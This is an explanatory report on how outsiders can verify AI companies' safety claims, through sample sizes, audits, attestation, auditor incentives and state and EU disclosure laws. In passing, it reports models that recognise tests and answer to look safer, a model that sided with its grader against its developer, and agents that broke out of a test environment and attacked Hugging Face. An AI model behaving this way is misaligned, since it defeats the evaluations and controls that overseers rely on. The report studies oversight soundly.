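Some claims are too vague to verify. OpenAI's statement that its bioweapons monitor has "comparable rates of recall and precision" to its other systems contains no number, so no test could contradict it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a general problem with the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

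Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. She thinks the most urgent need is for much more evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators. In her view, the investigators should publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views and have to trust only that nobody is lying. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator, and it would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which their public documents rarely describe in enough detail.

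*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a reply to Cotra, although it appeared eight months earlier. It describes four levels of audit and calls the lowest "achievable now". Many of the checks it proposes don't depend on settled science. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it describes, followed its own release rules, and is giving customers the model it tested. The British government's AI Security Institute takes a position in between. It considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but still calls them critical for encouraging companies to make their best efforts.

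These positions conflict less than they seem to. Cotra also considers auditing valuable, and her argument is about loss of control, where nobody knows which test results would show that a model is safe. It doesn't apply to a claim that a summarizer drops deadlines from 8% of long contracts, which an outsider could check today. A company's claim that its catastrophic risk is "low" is harder to verify. An auditor could confirm every step the company took and still not know whether the claim was true, while readers might take the audit as proof of safety. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible limitations of audits.

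Reporting standards can make claims more precise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and includes examples of good reporting. It found that published reports often lack the information outsiders need to judge a test's rigor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three reports that leading developers released that spring. STREAM covers only one subject so far, but a similar checklist for contract summaries would require the company to publish its prompt, its scoring rule and how it chose the contracts.

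Outside evaluators need reporting standards too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and what access they had to the model. A reader who sees that "independent experts" tested a model can't tell how long they spent on it, or whether they saw internal records or used only the public chatbot.

A company can meet every item on a checklist and still report a false number, but meeting the checklist gives an outsider enough detail to discover that the number is false.

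### How many clean runs a claim needs

Developers like to report that a model never failed in testing. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

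To support a claim of "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000" with 95% confidence, a company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The factor of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

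If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 runs would support only "fewer than 1.6 in 1,000". The company would need about 4,750 runs with only one failure to support its original claim.

Some claims therefore take a lot of work to support. If two lawyers each spend an hour checking a contract summary, 3,000 summaries take 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time lawyer. A claim of "fewer than 1 in 100" takes a tenth of that time. A small company would do better to make the weaker claim and support it properly.

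The runs also have to be independent. If a company runs 100 prompts 30 times each, it has 3,000 runs but may have tested only 100 situations, because a model that fails on a prompt will often fail on it every time. In the worst case, finding no failures on the 100 prompts shows only that the model fails on fewer than about 3% of similar prompts.

Even 3,000 independent runs don't measure performance under conditions that the company didn't test. Suppose the summarizer handled 3,000 two-page leases without a mistake but misses a deadline in 8% of long contracts. If a tenth of a customer's contracts are long, that customer would see an overall failure rate of about 0.8%, eight times the supposed maximum. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about security tests. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will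 probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't choose their tasks from that set.

Attackers also change their methods until something works, so their attempts are not a random sample. The model itself may behave differently in a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some adjust their answers to look safer. If a model passes a test it recognized, that is weak evidence of how it will treat a customer.

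### Testing by outsiders

The most common check on a developer's claims is third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company test the model. For an open-weight model on Hugging Face, anyone can download the files without asking permission, confirm that they match the tested version and rerun the test if the developer has published the test materials.

Suppose an evaluator tests the claimed failure rate of 8% on 100 new contracts of the same kind. If the claim is right, the evaluator would find 15 or more bad summaries only about 1.3% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the card understates the failure rate. A result of 12 or more would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it would be weak evidence. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to detect a large error, but detecting a small one would take many more contracts.

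Closed models are harder to check, because the company runs them on its own servers and can change them at any time. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, and often left out details of their methods. Testers also paid more attention to what models can do than to companies' safeguards.

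Better access helps evaluators find problems. SecureBio found the weakness in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had supplied a version without the usual filters. But an evaluator who tests one version can't tell what the company found in its own tests or how other versions behave.

METR has insisted that an evaluation is not an audit. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic was a set of informal pilots, and that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

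### Audits with access to internal records

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and conduct against a stated standard, with access to internal evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes from AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

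| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden systems; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; sample logs, decision records, staff interviews, the model without safeguards | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
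| 3 | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they expected the second level to be feasible by mid-2026 and considered the fourth infeasible at the time. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

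For model cards, the second level matters most because it is the only one at which an auditor can expect to catch a company that publishes its good results and omits the bad ones. At this level, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that the company conducted them as described, and compares the published results with the test logs.

Selective reporting can make even honest data misleading. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 1,000 runs. It has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a company starts a new set of 3,000 runs whenever it sees a failure, it has about a 64% chance of getting a clean set within 20 tries. It could publish only that set, and every number in the card would be accurate. Developers do test many variants before a release. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites a study that found Meta had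 tested 27 private variants in the lead-up to Llama 4.

Scientists guard against selective reporting with pre-registration, in which they record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. If a developer deposited its test plans with an outside body, anyone could later see which planned tests were missing from the card. Pre-registration wouldn't reveal tests that the developer never registered, so an auditor would still need to check the logs.

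An audit can also be accurate about the system it examined but not about the systems in use. The auditor may examine a company's well-controlled flagship product but never see a riskier custom version made for one large customer. The company may also change a filter, a hidden instruction or the model's tools the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to compare the audited model with the live one, for example by checking whether the two produce statistically similar answers.

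They also propose that an audit's conclusion lapse automatically when something important changes. A certificate for the contract summarizer might cover version 2.1 at default settings, and expire if the company switched to version 2.2 or turned off its date checker. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to make a conclusion lapse.

Auditors can also check safeguards while the product is in use. They might send 300 requests that the company's monitor should flag, then look for the alerts in the company's records. If the monitor caught all 300, it would miss fewer than about 1% of similar requests. The records would also show how quickly staff responded. This would test claims such as OpenAI's assurances of "robust monitoring", which California is challenging in court.

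Some evaluators also want to examine how the company trained the model. MINT Research describes a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Apollo argues that a model may start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before the final version, the only one most outsiders test. It wants access to intermediate versions, then to training data, and then to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. In one scenario, Apollo found that a late version of an experimental OpenAI model sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

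Developers already do some of this work themselves, but outsiders can't check an internal review. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't measured how well its checks on training environments work, and that those checks missed some problems. Apollo hopes to conduct these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them.

### Technical proof that a test took place

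Attestation is a technical proof that a specific test was run on a specific model and gave the reported result. It could let outsiders rely much less on a company's word, without requiring the company to hand over its model.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that relies on mathematics alone. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed. The developer then runs the test and produces a zkSNARK for each answer, which proves that a model with that fingerprint gave that answer without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proofs and work out the score.

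A customer can later ask the company to prove that the same model produced a particular answer. If the company secretly sent 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a customer who checked 60 random answers this way would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computing. South and colleagues needed a separate proof for every token a language model produced, and their language models were small ones based on nanoGPT, a program for reproducing GPT-2. They suggest giving the customer the answer immediately and the proof later, which removes the wait for the answer but doesn't reduce the computing.

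Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip signs a record of what ran inside it. *Laminator* (2024) uses such records to build verifiable "property cards", including a working prototype on Intel chips. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full procedure:

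1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a record linking the model, the test and the score.
4. The record goes into a public log.
5. When customers use the model in an enclave, they receive proof that it is the one in the log.

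In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU and about 110 times slower.

The cost is still low for a small model. A test with 3,000 exchanges of 300 tokens each would cost about $52 and take just under six days in the enclave, compared with about a dollar and 75 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a suitable GPU could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

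Accuracy was a bigger problem. The model had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The signed record would prove the compressed model's score, but a customer using the full model would be using a different version from the one tested. The same applies to safety results, although the two versions had almost the same results on a test of toxic replies, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

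In August 2026, Google DeepMind took part in the first double-blind evaluation of a commercial model from a leading laboratory. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators normally had to show the company their questions, or the company had to hand over its model. In this trial, the company did not see the questions and the evaluators did not receive the model. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts inside an enclave on Google's cloud. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, in 2024, used only the old GPT-2 model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

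The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to MINT Research's account of the technical report, which takes that figure from the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. In the trial, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the record of what had run, so outsiders still had to trust Google, whose model was being evaluated.

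| Method | Largest language model | Main cost | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof (South and colleagues) | A small model based on nanoGPT | One proof for every token | The proof software |
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 48 times the price of a GPU | Amazon, which supplies the enclave |
| Enclave on a GPU (Google DeepMind trial) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Legal work and code review | The chipmakers and Google |

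The Google trial ran on a single GPU, and its organizers describe GPU clusters as the next step. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a line already more than a year old, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for the flagship models in the longest system cards. AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and published no score, so the trial tested the method without confirming or refuting anything in a Gemini model card.

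Even with larger enclaves, a company could attest to a perfect score on two-page leases and never mention the long contracts. A signed score also can't show that a test measures what the company says it does. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a model that solves mathematics olympiad problems. Its success doesn't show that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, since that also takes common sense and adaptability. Somebody who understands the subject has to judge whether the test supports the claim.

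### Who pays, who grants access and who can publish

Even with perfect access, an auditor is of little use if it depends on the company too much to risk upsetting it. In finance, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would struggle to keep each client below that share because there are so few leading developers. A fee that stays the same whatever the result helps, but the auditor may still hope for more work next year.

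AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and took no payment for the Google trial. It accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a larger scale. Companies could contribute to a shared fund, or follow a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The second seems more practical because the company still pays but cannot pick a lenient auditor, though someone else would have to choose the auditor.

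Developers can also influence an audit by deciding what the auditor sees. In METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training. OpenAI reported that training had reinforced complex cheating, and no outsider could examine that finding in the same depth.

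Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Either arrangement could give evaluators more regular access, but they would not be independent if the companies could end it after an unwelcome finding.

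Evaluators also need the right to publish disagreement. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and respond to a draft, with its objections on record. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report. That is reasonable as long as the company can remove only secrets, because readers will see only the audits that went well if it can also remove criticism. A simple precaution is to publish the contract's terms on access, payment and publication with the findings.

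Even Cotra's team at METR had to compromise in its Hugging Face investigation, publishing its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits, and its 48 contributors include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which could get more work or influence if audits became routine. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, an audit devoted to bioweapons would not help a parent worried about what a chatbot tells a teenager.

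### Researchers who test without permission

Researchers who don't need a company's invitation can look for problems it would prefer not to discuss. But a serious test of a safeguard involves trying to break it, which the company's terms of use may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action, and its automated systems may be unable to distinguish researchers from attackers.

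Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which protect good-faith researchers from these consequences if they follow established good practice. Without that condition, the protection would also help someone who stole customers' data and called it research. Software companies already do something similar with bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report security flaws.

Under a workable policy, a researcher might register an account for testing, avoid other people's data, and tell the company about dangerous flaws before publishing them. In return, the company would promise not to close the account or sue the researcher. It should also promise not to train its models on the researcher's prompts, because a model trained on them could pass the researcher's tests without becoming safer in general.

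A company can waive its own terms but not the criminal law, so a safe harbor wouldn't let most researchers test OpenAI's classifier on real images of child abuse.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Training methods and customers' data are valuable too, and an auditor who works for several companies might accidentally pass on secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that these concerns make many companies hesitate to grant deep access.

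Companies planning a merger routinely let a small team examine confidential records in a closed environment. AI auditors could likewise work at the company's offices, on its computers and under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy therefore justifies controlling access but rarely justifies refusing it. If a company refuses without a good explanation, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, the companies with the most to hide would gain by refusing.

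Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. A second-level audit at $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, the threshold for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. It would be unreasonable to expect one from a student with a free model on Hugging Face. The student can instead publish the test questions, code and raw answers so that anyone can repeat the test. Buyers can also run their own tests. Before signing a contract, a law firm can run 100 of its own documents through a summarizer and count the mistakes. This also shows whether the developer's test resembles the firm's real work, which an expensive audit might not show.

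More money can't fully solve the problem of speed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so a four-month audit would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Checks on a company's general practices stay current for longer, and auditors can rerun automated tests with each release, but judgments that need expert interviews and months of reading can't keep up with a new model every ten weeks.

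*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* raises the more basic objection that evaluations make sense only if regulations require someone to act on the results, and that no such regulations exist. This is too sweeping for everyday failures, because a law firm that finds a high error rate can buy another product. It is more persuasive for catastrophic risks, because most victims of a released bioweapon would not be the developer's customers and couldn't protect themselves by switching to a rival.

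## Disclosure laws and proposals to change the incentives

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that make AI developers disclose some risks. Such a law is most useful if it requires developers to state risks specifically and let someone check them. The three American laws require developers to state catastrophic risks but not everyday failures. They mostly let developers decide how much detail to give, and only Illinois will require regular independent checks.

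### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties, set out in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer that releases one must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but none of these items covers how the model fails.

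Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include in their reports a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. A system card or model card that contains the required information satisfies the law, so the leading laboratories' cards are now partly legal documents.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. A risk qualifies only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths through separate conversations, they would probably not qualify because they would not count as a single incident.

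The law also "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. A company could write that it had assessed whether its model could help make a biological weapon, found the risk low and involved an outside evaluator. That would arguably cover the main topics without naming a test or giving a score or threshold.

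SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This is more forgiving than California's older Unfair Competition Law, under which an honest mistake can count as deception. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions later.

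Nobody routinely checks whether companies comply with SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the audits to satisfy opponents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general suspecting a violation.

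New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment that gave it its final form, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, with a few useful differences. A large developer's framework must describe its practices "in detail". Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $3 million for violations after the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York first planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The state also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

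A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules and consider further publication requirements. It could, for example, ask developers to publish the number of attempts and failures in each safety test. This power may matter more than the words "in detail", which a company and a regulator could easily interpret differently.

Illinois goes furthest in checking whether companies comply. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before the final vote, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's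 internal controls and explain its own methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

In that version, the audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency, including the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who takes the ban seriously would have to compare a system card's claims about catastrophic risk with the company's records. The weakness is that the company chooses its auditor, although it can't pay according to the result and neither side can have a financial interest in the other.

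The bill also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare companies, but it would not ensure that the numbers they report are accurate.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a useful model card. Under Article 53, a company that provides a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of these powerful models and, with some exceptions, bring in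 outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary of the report, or none of it.

| Law | Which risks must the developer state? | How specifically? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic ones | No set standard | The attorney general can sue; no routine check |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic ones | Framework "in detail"; a new office can ask for more | The office and the attorney general; no audit |
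| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic ones | No set standard, but in machine-readable form | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Limitations, to businesses building on the model; systemic risks, to regulators | Annexes and the Code list the contents | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's decision to let companies design their own safety measures while the state collects evidence for better laws later. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad practice. That is a sensible reason to start with light rules. However, the report also notes that California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and the evidence will be poor if the frameworks are vague.

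### When a company writes its own standard

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a company's framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, and the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with that rating, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

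OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. OpenAI wrote there that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project's reading has only one condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

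OpenAI also had to show that the model didn't meet the second condition. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, its conclusion depended on a measurement it considered incomplete.

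SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but the same section has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. Good faith would therefore help OpenAI with only part of the accusation. For the rest, OpenAI would have to convince a court that its reading of its framework was correct, and the framework's ambiguity makes that easier. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, although adding one would give companies a reason to write clearly.

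The timing also favored OpenAI, because readers learned how it interpreted its rule only when it released the model. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A clarification in a system card doesn't trigger this duty, even though this one determined whether a whole set of safeguards applied.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. According to Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law has some effect, because a broken promise can now lead to a penalty. But precise promises carry more risk than vague ones, as they do with deception claims. A promise of "monitoring appropriate to the risk" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise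 to review every alert within an hour.

### Models below the thresholds

Few models on Hugging Face come near California's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

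6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23

That is about one 140th of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and that is still less than half the threshold. The tens of thousands of unfilled risk sections on Hugging Face therefore break none of the three state laws. Exempting hobbyists is reasonable, but the exemption also covers models that businesses use every day.

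The threshold may also exclude some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a company that has trained one very large model doesn't have to report on its smaller ones. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, it could have released some of these models without a report. It publishes long system cards anyway, but the law wouldn't require a more secretive company to do the same.

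The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of a model that took 5 × 10^25 would face the EU's stricter duties but not California's. However, the EU exempts the developers of many free, open-source models below its threshold from having to explain the models' limitations to businesses that use them. Those businesses often have little information about the models besides the model card.

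California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. One option is a threshold based on what a model can do, which would keep up better as training becomes more efficient. But somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to test it poorly.

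### Why the July breakout didn't count

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It is hard to think of a clearer example of a developer losing control. Yet the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" suggests why:

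| Incidents that developers must report | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | The agents attacked another company's systems, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but without any known injuries |
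| Deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but "materially higher" is a matter of judgment |

Before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to cover only incidents that caused harm. This undermines the purpose of incident reports, which are most valuable when they reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

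The duty to publish a transparency report didn't apply either, because it starts when a developer makes a model available to others, and these models were still experimental. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the summaries are confidential. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November, he relied on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

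The law also did not cover other incidents. Mission Local lists breaches by models from Anthropic and Meta, and the hijacking of a German website in May by autonomous agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI. New York and Illinois copied California's four categories almost word for word, so a repeat of the July attack might not be reportable in those states either.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the July attack well and doesn't depend on anyone being injured. But the legislative session was days from its end. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new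 safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Generic text in company filings

Even a law that covers the right models and incidents may produce vague statements, as US securities law has. Publicly traded companies must describe their material risks in regular filings, and they can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the statements were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

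Chincholikar and Chawla examined what companies write after something has gone wrong. For *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), they matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies, and searched each company's filings from the following 12 months:

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
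| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often a poor match. Only 84 of the 278 passages concerned both the technology and the type of harm involved. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, for example, a warning that chatbots may infringe copyright would match the technology but not the harm.

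The few companies that disclosed an incident or its consequences generally had a financial or legal reason to. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car company, Cruise.

None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one person's injury may make no difference to the value of Alphabet. The results also depend heavily on a few companies, since Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents. But the search seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents where they had found no specific disclosure, and still found none.

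In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after each one to see whether companies had warned of that type of risk in advance. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news media. Companies tend to describe risks that could cost them money, and harm spread across the public rarely leads to a lawsuit.

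The history of cybersecurity disclosure is a warning for lawmakers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' statements about cybersecurity risk used to be associated with later breaches. After regulators issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. The association weakened, which made the statements less useful for telling which companies were at greater risk.

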